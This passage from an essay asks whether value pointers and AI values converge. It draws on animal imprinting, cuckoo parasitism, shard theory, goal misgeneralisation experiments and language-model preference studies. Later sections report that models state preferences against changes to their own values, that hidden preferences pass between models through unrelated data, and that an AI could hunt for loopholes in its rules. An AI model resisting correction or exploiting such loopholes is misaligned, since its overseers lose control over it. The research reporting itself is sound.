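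Such a machine also has to choose a world model. If it uses the human's, it inherits the human's mistakes, but a more accurate model may contain no variable for what the human wants. Wentworth's argument treats people as ideal reasoners with a definite utility function, which probably makes the problem look easier than it is. Real people are often unsure what they want, as well as whether they have it.

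### What genes can specify

Genes influence what an animal wants before its brain has learned any concepts. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Alex Turner argues that genes cannot attach a feeling directly to a learned concept. A person's concept of death forms in parts of the brain that learn from experience, and nothing fixes in advance which neurons will encode it. Genes therefore can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes the person afraid. Turner thinks the same is true of thoughts about family, cheating on a partner or another person's higher status.

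Genes can specify circuits that respond to raw sensory signals, because the nerve cells that carry those signals are in predictable places. An inborn circuit connected to the eye could trigger a reward in response to cute faces. Byrnes gives the example of a brainstem circuit in mice that makes them run when a dark shape expands in the upper part of their view. The shape is usually a bird, but the mouse doesn't need a concept of a bird to run.

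Turner cites people who are blind from birth as evidence against the idea that concepts form in roughly the same places in everyone's brain, which would let genes specify their location. Blind people's brains develop very different functional areas, so a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it. Yet they still care about others. Turner accepts that selection might have found another way to detect such thoughts, but has at different times estimated only a 3% to 8% chance that genes have access to several of them.

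Several commenters thought that this underestimates what genes can do. Kulveit pointed out that organisms were finding food and avoiding danger long before complex brains existed, so genes already controlled elaborate systems for regulating the body. A newer brain could receive signals from those systems, such as hunger, and learn which things in the world affect them. Another commenter suggested that an inborn circuit need only roughly match a learned one early in learning, and could then give way to it. In both replies, the inborn signals are richer than Turner's examples suggest, but the brain still has to learn what they refer to.

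Human fears may work in a similar way. A commenter describes a more recent account in which the visual system prioritizes shapes like those of snakes and spiders, which makes people more likely to learn to fear these animals. Psychologists once thought the fear itself was inborn.

### How a chick comes to follow its mother

Newly hatched chicks follow their mother and learn to recognise her, a process called filial imprinting. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) reviews decades of experiments that separate this process into stages.

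Imprinting begins with an inborn preference. Chicks that have never seen a hen will approach a stuffed jungle fowl, mainly because of the arrangement of features on its head and neck. The preference is far from exact. They will also approach a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat, though polecats eat chickens. The preference appears only after mild disturbance, such as handling, and not in chicks left quietly in a dark incubator. Chicks are also drawn to the way animals move. *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* reports that chicks hatched in darkness, when shown animations made only of moving dots, preferred dots that moved like an animal, including a cat.

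The chick then learns about whatever it has approached. This learning happens during a sensitive period in the first days after hatching. Thyroid hormones help control the period, but injecting more of them cannot extend it beyond about ten days.

Chicks can learn to prefer almost any object. Fifteen minutes with a rotating red box, lit from inside, produces a preference that lasts at least two days. In one experiment, each chick spent two hours with whichever of two artificial objects it had liked less, and the share of approaches to that object rose from 40% to 73%. With more than three hours of exposure, chicks can tell one stuffed fowl from another with similar plumage. After brief exposure, they temporarily prefer slight novelty, which probably helps them learn what their mother looks like from different angles.

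A chick's brain seems to handle inborn preferences and learning separately. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* reports that damage to one region of the forebrain eliminated learned preferences for coloured boxes and cylinders but only reduced the preference for a stuffed fowl. According to the standard explanation, the two-process theory, the inborn preference brings the chick close to a suitable animal, and imprinting then attaches the chick to that individual. Researchers have proposed a similar theory for human newborns, who pay special attention to face-like patterns and then learn individual faces.

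In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests how the two processes might connect. A crude inborn detector responds to anything like a mother and sends a training signal to a small predictor, which learns to recognise what the animal is seeing at the time. The training stops when the sensitive period ends. The predictor's output runs to a fixed place in the brain, so genes can specify a connection from there to a reward for staying close.

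Byrnes presents this as a plausible sketch and admits to not having read the imprinting literature deeply. The sketch explains how genes could make a chick care about a particular individual even though they contain no description of that individual. But McCabe's evidence suggests that the attachment does not become permanent all at once. A chick's preference weakens if the chick spends time with a different object the next day, especially after short training. Sleep in the hours after training also matters. Chicks allowed to rest during this period later made 85% of their approaches towards the familiar object, while those that researchers kept disturbing made only 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

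### The warbler and the cuckoo

Cuckoos exploit the crude cues that make birds feed their young. The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of other species, such as reed warblers. The cuckoo chick pushes the warblers' eggs or young out of the nest, and the warblers keep feeding it.

Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation*, found that reed warblers decide how much food to bring by combining what they see with what they hear. A hungry brood presents several open mouths and a lot of noise. A cuckoo chick has only one mouth, but it compensates with its calls, which make the parents work as hard as they would for a whole brood of warblers. Robins, dunnocks and reed warblers gave ordinary chicks no extra food when researchers reddened the chicks' mouths, according to *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo* (1999). This result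 counts against the common earlier view that the cuckoo's bright red mouth is a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated signal that provokes a stronger response than the real thing.

Feeding whatever begs in its nest usually helps a warbler raise its own offspring, but not when the begging chick is a cuckoo. We could describe the warbler as wanting to feed its own young and mistaking the cuckoo for one of them, or as wanting to feed any begging chick in its nest and making no mistake. Its behaviour fits both descriptions. In either case, the pointer fails to lead to the young whose survival selection favoured.

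The same signal does not work on every species. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, played recordings beside barn swallow nests for an hour at a time, expecting cuckoo calls to make the parents bring more food. Both parents brought less when they heard cuckoos raised by reed warblers, and the fathers also brought less when they heard a cuckoo raised by swallows. The cuckoo recordings were slightly quieter than those of swallow chicks, but the fathers also brought less food than when the speaker was silent. A call that fools reed warblers therefore may not fool another species, although some cuckoos can adapt. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes young Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos that changed their calls to match those of a new host's chicks.

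It seems odd that selection has not corrected the mistake, since many of the same birds throw out cuckoo eggs that look very like their own. The biologist Arnon Lotem proposed that learning to recognise chicks would be dangerous, because a bird whose first brood was a single cuckoo would learn that its young look like cuckoos and reject its own chicks in later years. Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, objects that many birds reject foreign eggs in their first breeding season, so their recognition may not depend on this kind of learning. Grim instead favours the explanation that birds that are good at removing eggs rarely meet a cuckoo chick, so there is little selection pressure to recognise one.

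Small Australian birds called gerygones show that selection can improve a crude pointer if errors are common and harmful enough. They accept the little bronze-cuckoo's dark eggs, which are hard to see inside the gerygones' domed nests, but parents have thrown out living cuckoo chicks. The evidence comes from two studies with small samples, and in one of them parents sometimes made errors.

### Two accounts of human values

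Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the human brain and starts with essentially random connections. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn circuits that send rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. Humans and squirrels may have roughly similar learning algorithms, but they learn different things because the human steering subsystem rewards high status and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts. This example is deliberately oversimplified, since the steering subsystem has no concept of status and must detect it through cruder signals.

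One such signal might come from imagining other people's feelings. The pattern of activity for "his stomach is getting punched" overlaps with the pattern for "my stomach is getting punched", so the first can cause a faint version of the reaction to the second. Byrnes suggests that inborn circuits could detect this faint reaction and respond with sympathy, envy or satisfaction at a rival's pain. The same signal could therefore help produce kindness or cruelty, depending on what selection connected it to.

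Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, places more emphasis on an individual's history. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes values as influences on decisions, each activated by particular contexts. Suppose someone tells a joke and a friend smiles. The smile triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke or to meet the friend. Similar thoughts then become more likely in similar situations. After many such events, the person has a "shard" that favours friendship, although no gene refers to friendship and the original reward may have been for something as simple as a smile.

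Both accounts assume that the brain learns most of its concepts and that inborn circuits supply the rewards. They differ mainly in emphasis, so their predictions about other species overlap. On Byrnes's account, species differ most in their inborn drives. Any intelligent species would need some form of curiosity, at least while young, because an agent that knows nothing cannot yet have learned that information is useful. It might also need to pay special attention to certain things, as human babies do to faces and speech. But Byrnes considers social instincts unnecessary for intelligence, so those could vary greatly or be absent.

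Shard theory also predicts that species with different rewards will acquire different values, but it adds that values depend on what each species can do and what happens to its members. An animal that never learns to read can't come to value reading. Two members of one species could have identical rewards and still acquire different values, because different thoughts preceded their rewards. Comparisons between species would therefore be hard to interpret unless researchers also controlled the animals' upbringing.

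Genetic differences between people help explain differences in their values, and *The heritability of human values* uses this as an objection to shard theory. The finding shows that people don't all start learning from identical conditions, but genes could have this effect by making some rewards stronger than others, without specifying any learned concept. A reply in the discussion estimates that describing the inborn reward circuits would take thousands of lines of simplified computer code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. If that is even roughly right, most specific human desires must come from relatively simple inborn reward circuits interacting with a long history of learning.

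### Rewards that fit more than one goal

Engineers who train a machine with rewards are in a similar position to the genome. They can specify when the machine gets a reward, but not which of its future concepts the reward will attach to.

The best-known demonstration used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still avoid the obstacles, so it had kept its skills but was not using them to get the coin. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation. During training, getting the coin and going to the far right always earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour either goal. Placing the coin at random in even a small share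 of the training levels made the agent much more likely to collect it.

The agent may have learned only a habit of moving right, which would hardly count as a goal. Later work shows more clearly how accidental the outcome can be. In one of the original team's mazes, agents trained to find a yellow object of a certain shape later had to choose between an object of the right colour and one of the right shape. They preferred the colour. In 2023, Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek trained more than a thousand agents on a simplified version. They found that the agents had learned to detect the object through a particular colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Changing only the random starting point of the training could produce an agent with different preferences. This supports the earlier point that accidents of training could give two civilizations' machines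 different goals.

Wentworth proposed a more direct approach in 2022, called retargeting the search. Suppose a trained AI can search for ways to achieve whatever target it is given, and its world model contains a concept close to what its builders want. Researchers could find the search process and the concept inside the network, then make the concept the target of the search. This would avoid the genome's problem, because they can examine concepts after the machine has learned them.

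A small experiment from 2023 suggests that this is partly feasible. Ulisse Mini, Turner and others studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze, much as shard theory would predict. The team found 11 channels in the network that tracked the cheese's position. By changing the activity in one of them, they could often steer the network towards a place they chose.

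The experiment did not involve a general search process, and a location in a maze is much simpler than a human value. An AI that relied mostly on learned shortcuts might have no single place to insert a target. Its concept of the target might also work well for ordinary cases but fail when a powerful search turned up extreme ones, just as image classifiers fail when someone searches for pictures that fool them. *Convergence of abstractions* supports a similar approach but calls it "far from a sufficient plan" for building safe superintelligence.

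### When the world model changes

A pointer can also lose its target later, when an agent discovers that the world does not contain what it wanted. In 2011, Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things a world model treats as existing. De Blanc suggested matching the states of the old model to those of the new one so that the two models behave as similarly as possible. Each new state would then take on the utility of the old states it matched.

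Suppose that Alice gives a happy ghost a utility of 1 and a sad one 0, and then learns that the wind rings the bells. A simple version of de Blanc's idea would give each type of wind a utility based on how likely she used to think it was that the ghost was happy on evenings with that wind. In a strong wind both bells ring, which used to make her 94% sure that the ghost was happy, so a strong wind gets a utility of 0.94. Still air gets 0.06. A fitful wind gets 0.5, the average over the different ways the bells might ring. So Alice should now hope for strong winds. The calculation gives a definite answer, but it doesn't explain why someone who cared about a ghost should care about the wind.

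Most of what people value survives discoveries better than ghosts do. Someone who learns that animals are made of cells still cares about their dog, because "dog" is still a useful concept. Goals that refer to stable patterns should therefore survive improvements in an agent's knowledge more often than goals that refer to mistakes. This would gradually remove ghosts from the goals of well-informed civilizations, but it would not determine which of the remaining patterns they cared about.

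### How much of this would recur

Some form of pointer is probably universal among agents that learn their concepts and have goals about what they have learned. An agent with only fixed reactions, like the mouse's response to a dark shape, doesn't need one. Whether other civilizations' animals would also combine crude inborn cues with learning is less certain. The argument that genes can't locate a learned concept should apply to any inherited instructions that are much shorter than a description of what the animal will learn. But the animal evidence for independent origins is weak. Spiny mice imprint on smells, and newborns exposed to cinnamon or cumin come to prefer that smell, but mice and chickens are both vertebrates and may have inherited imprinting from a common ancestor. Byrnes thinks that even the division between learning and steering may go back to the common ancestor of humans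 and fruit flies.

The cues look much more accidental. A chick responds to the layout of a bird's face and a warbler to the calls of a brood, and an alien parent might respond to an electric field. The targets also depend on what is nearby, as when chicks followed red boxes.

*Convergence of abstractions* gives a reason for more optimism. If the environment largely determines which concepts a mind forms, an AI is more likely to have an accurate concept of what its builders value, and they need only connect its motivation to that concept. There would also be fewer slightly wrong concepts to connect it to by mistake, because a crude cue would usually lead to one of a limited number of natural concepts. Imprinting provides some support for this. Chicks learn to recognise a whole individual from different angles, and McCabe describes ducklings that imprinted on a pair of matching objects and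 then preferred new pairs that also matched, which means they had imprinted on the relation "the same" rather than on a property of either object.

However, a pointer can pick out the wrong concept even when that concept is natural. The coin and the end of the level are both natural concepts, as are "my chick" and "a hungry chick in my nest". Natural abstractions would make it easier for one civilization to understand what another's agents want, and for engineers to point an agent at a target they had already chosen. They would lead different civilizations to the same goals only if something else made those civilizations choose the same target.

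## Values and the concept of good in language models

Language models are the only case where researchers can compare the apparent values of many artificial minds. A model's preference here means only its tendency to choose one outcome over another when asked. Models from different companies have very similar preferences, either because values converge or because the companies train their models in similar ways.

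### Turning choices into utilities

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 language models on 500 written outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". In each question, the model had to choose between two outcomes, labelled A and B. The researchers repeated the questions and swapped the order of the outcomes, so that a habit of answering "A" would not look like a preference. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so a program selected the most informative pairs to test.

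They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because a model's answers vary, each utility is a bell curve with a mean, μ, and a variance, σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has a mean of 1.5, y has a mean of 0.5 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better the fitted utilities predict a model's choices, the closer those choices are to one consistent ranking.

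Utility functions fit the models' preferences better as the models grew. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen trios of outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

To compare two models, Mazeika and colleagues treated each model's utilities as a list, u, and calculated the cosine similarity:

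Σ u_A(o) × u_B(o) / (‖u_A‖ × ‖u_B‖)

The similarity score for two models' lists of values is 1 if one list is a scaled copy of the other and −1 if one is the exact reverse. Models that performed better on a test of general knowledge had substantially more similar values, including models from different families. People would not always endorse the shared values. GPT-4o, for example, implicitly treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life.

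Part of the trend could come from noise. Suppose two small models have identical preferences, but half of the variation in their fitted utilities is random error. The correlation between them would be only 0.5. If the error fell to 10% in larger models, the correlation would rise to 0.9 without any change in values. Larger models answer more consistently, so reduced noise probably explains some of the increase, but it doesn't explain why the largest models agree as much as they do.

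### Rankings that change with the task

A single ranking may also describe a model's preferences poorly. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare 50 outcomes, either in answer to a plain question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across settings was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of the regions when asked the plain question.

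The most capable of the five models was the most sensitive to the setting, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models approach one fixed set of values as they improve. But the models shifted in similar ways. When Trhlik and colleagues had them compare countries, all five favoured poorer countries more than usual in the video script and richer ones more than usual in the plain question. The models may have learned the same associations between kinds of writing and kinds of opinion, presumably from human text.

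*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several rankings explain the choices of seven models better than any single ranking does. Suppose a model answers each question by picking one of the rankings A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B at random. It will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and will choose B over C and C over A equally often. No single utility function can produce this cycle, however much noise is added. Two models with different rankings can therefore make the same choices on average, and models that share some rankings can still differ on average.

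*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applied the fitting method to seven newer models and correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. But it also found a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. The utilities are therefore good evidence of how models answer this kind of question, but weaker evidence of what they would pursue.

### Four explanations for the agreement

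The agreement has at least four possible causes. One is preference training, in which a company trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people or other models have rated highly.

| Possible cause | Prediction | Experiment that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Common human text | Models agree before any preference training | Train identical models on text from different cultures |
| Similar preference training | Agreement rises after this training | Give copies of one model different preference training |
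| Learning from other models' output | Agreement grows as model-written text spreads | Add or remove model-written text |
| Real convergence of values | Agreement survives all these changes | Compare capable agents that never learned from human records |

Mazeika and colleagues hypothesize that common text is the main cause of the similarity, while *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) attributes it to preference training and similar methods. The latter study tested ten models from American and Chinese companies on 3,000 everyday dilemmas, and the values behind their choices correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair. The average of 47 human participants also correlated with the models at 0.99, although individual people varied widely and the models formed two tight clusters. The models therefore resemble an average person, which could result from learning from many people's writing or from training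 on many people's ratings. Comparing only finished models can't distinguish between these explanations.

Retraining a single model is more informative. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model's utilities to match those of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in new scenarios. The model had already been trained on the usual text, so neither that text nor the model's capability had fixed its values permanently. This is evidence against the strongest form of convergence, in which every sufficiently capable model must hold the same values.

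Some evidence suggests that models share tastes that people don't. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) compared the sentences that models and human readers chose to highlight in 120 web documents. Two models from 2024 agreed with each other 1.4 times as much as two readers did, and two models from 2026 agreed 4.4 times as much. No model predicted a reader's choices detectably better than another reader could. Models that had simply learned the average reader's taste should have done so, because averaging cancels out individual quirks. Highlighting sentences is not a test of values, however, and the extra agreement could come from similar preference training or from models learning from each other's output.

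None of these studies can isolate real convergence, because every language model learns from human text.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

Researchers have tested learning from another model's output more directly. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which one model acquires another's preference from apparently unrelated data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure:

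1. Give a "teacher" model a preference, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. Have it continue sequences of numbers.
3. Train a "student" model on these continuations, after removing any reference to the preference.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favourite. Cloud and colleagues found that this happened only when the teacher and student had the same weights (connection strengths) before training.

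As a simplified example, suppose one weight affects both how often a model writes the number 7 and how highly it rates cats. Raising that weight to make a teacher model favour cats also makes it write more sevens. Training a student with the same starting weights to copy the sevens raises the same weight, so the student also rates cats more highly. A student with different starting weights may not pick up the preference, because its weights may not connect sevens with cats.

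More generally, let d be a small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let J record how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. The outputs then differ by about Jd. If the student's error is the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, one training step at a learning rate of η changes its weights by

step = η × Jᵀ(Jd)

and the overlap between this step and d is

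d · step = η × ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's weights, whatever the training data are about. This result doesn't guarantee that the student will acquire a particular preference, and it doesn't apply if the two models start from very different weights.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common. They counted a success whenever a student was more likely to choose the teacher's favourite animal than any student in a control group, whose teachers had no added preference. Most of these results come from Pythia, a family of small language models, and the last row pairs Pythia with OLMo, another family.

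| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Preferences can therefore pass between models with different starting weights, but the effect is much weaker. Some of the strongest results between different Pythia models required so much training that the students became worse at predicting text. Among the OLMo models, however, sharing only a body of text led to more successes than sharing only starting weights (48% against 37%).

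Tang and colleagues also found that transfer stayed weak until late in the models' original training, even when teacher and student were copies of the same partly trained model. Transfer must therefore depend on what the models have learned as well as on whether they share starting weights. This is a problem for *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which treats the teacher as essentially a random network and concludes that shared starting weights are required.

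*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the student model mainly learns a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity. Adding the teacher's vector to an ordinary model's activity largely reproduced the preference, and removing it from the teacher largely prevented the transfer. A preference may therefore have a compact form inside a model, but with side effects on unrelated outputs that depend on how that model developed. Two models could both favour cats but store the preference in incompatible ways, just as they can hold the same knowledge in different formats.

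The experiments do not show whether the student acquires a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teachers in earlier studies always favoured the thing in question. A student that names owls more often may like owls in the same sense as its teacher, with a value pointer attached to the concept of an owl, or the concept may only have become more active. Teachers that disliked owls could help to distinguish these possibilities.

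Preferences pass from one model family to another more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which this transfer through prose happened even after researchers had filtered the text. Models from different companies could therefore plausibly agree because they learned from other models' writing. Hidden signals in numbers should matter mainly between closely related models, and an alien machine's number sequences would be unlikely to pass on its preferences to ours.

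### Whether "good" is a natural abstraction

The agreement between models and people raises a question that Kulveit posed in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*: how robust is a model's concept of good? Some people believe that Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model, learned a fairly general one. It might be a natural abstraction, which capable learners would reach from human data and keep as they improved. Or it might match ours only within a narrow region and fail under a powerful search, like an image classifier's concept of an apple.

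Whether the concept of good is natural affects how far people should trust AI systems with important decisions. If it is, giving these systems more responsibility is safer, and repeatedly retraining a good system might even narrow its goals. If it is not, intensive reinforcement learning could exploit the differences between the model's concept and ours. Kulveit does not claim to know which is true.

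The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives some reasons for optimism. Language models learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, before developers try to shape their motives. By contrast, natural selection could not make our ancestors care about genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. Fairly simple training methods have also produced good behaviour that extends to many new situations, though not all.

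The concept of "good", like that of "justice", could matter to any alien that wanted to predict human behaviour. This would make it natural only for that purpose, in roughly the way that "chair" is, and would not show that the alien's species had the concept before meeting us.

One commenter on Kulveit's essay argued that "good" depends on our evolved social instincts, so all human cultures might converge on it while intelligent social insects, like Darwin's hive-bee people, might not. Another replied that concepts don't depend on instincts in this way, since people understand complete selfishness and complete altruism without being either completely selfish or completely altruistic. The reply is right that aliens could *understand* our concept without sharing our instincts, but they would still need a reason to form it.

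The changes that Trhlik and colleagues observed are some evidence for the narrow view. Rankings about human lives and animal welfare, where a general concept of good should be most useful, were among the least stable. However, a model that answers differently in a school essay may only be predicting what the essay's author would want to write, and Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish this from a change in values.

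Both views predict that models and people will agree on ordinary dilemmas, so such agreement can't show which view is right. A better test would be to search for actions that a model rates as extremely good and check whether people agree after careful thought. As a related test, one commenter proposed training one learner on another's judgements and checking whether both extend them to new cases in the same way.

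### How human-like safe motives must be

Carlsmith argues, in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, that AI systems could be safe even if their motives turn out to be rather alien. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce strange drives, which they think would lead to catastrophe in a powerful enough system. Carlsmith accepts that such drives are quite likely, and that if an AI pursued slightly wrong long-term goals with enormous power, the result could be almost worthless to us.

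But developers could aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, resist shutdown or otherwise go rogue, without having to build one that they would trust to run the world. The most important motives for such an AI concern actions rather than outcomes. An AI with a rule against lying, for example, would refuse to lie now even if that meant telling five lies later. Such a motive has to produce safe behaviour in the situations the AI actually meets, but it doesn't have to match any human concept exactly. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough for practical use even though someone can still construct pictures that fool them.

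The comparison is weaker for an AI that also pursues ambitious goals. Usually nobody is trying to fool a classifier that sorts holiday photographs, but an AI told to make as much money as possible without lying has a reason to look for profitable statements that fall just outside its concept of a lie. It would be searching for weak points in its own rules, the kind of pressure Kulveit worries about. Carlsmith recognises this danger and suggests also limiting AI systems' opportunities to go rogue. Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in machines cleverer than humans, and wants developers to stop doing so quickly.

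Whether "good" is a natural abstraction therefore matters less for a closely supervised assistant with modest tasks than for a system that nobody can correct.

### The values that developers write down

Developers also publish the values they want their models to have. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both (Newsroom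 America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The new version also commits models to cooperating when people monitor, correct or stop them (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice.

Microsoft's priorities are similar. In September 2026, it published a 37-page draft code of conduct centred on human control, which it intends to use in developing models from 2027 (Revell 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, had already promised to put human control ahead of maximum capability (Albergotti 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*).

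Anthropic trains its models using a written set of principles that it calls a constitution. The documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are not independent designs. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes OpenAI's update as echoing Anthropic's approach. Suleyman called Microsoft's code "a constitution of sorts" in an interview carried by Deccan Chronicle in *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The companies work in the same industry, read each other's publications and face many of the same customers and regulators. By the earlier test of independence, their agreement is weak evidence of convergence.

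Some of the overlap may nevertheless have a cause that other civilizations would share. Builders who can't check a powerful machine's goals have a reason to keep the ability to correct it or switch it off. This holds whatever they value, since a machine with the wrong goals would threaten almost any project. Independent designers might therefore often want control over their machines, at least until they could verify the machines' goals. The arrangement of company, developer and user, by contrast, reflects how OpenAI sells its products.

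Models also do not necessarily learn what their developers write down. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the updated Spec. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were less favourable towards future changes to their own values, although the models only stated this preference and did not act on it. If that pattern persists, machines from different developers could share a preference that no developer intended, which would fit Bostrom's prediction about goal preservation better than it fits any of the published documents.
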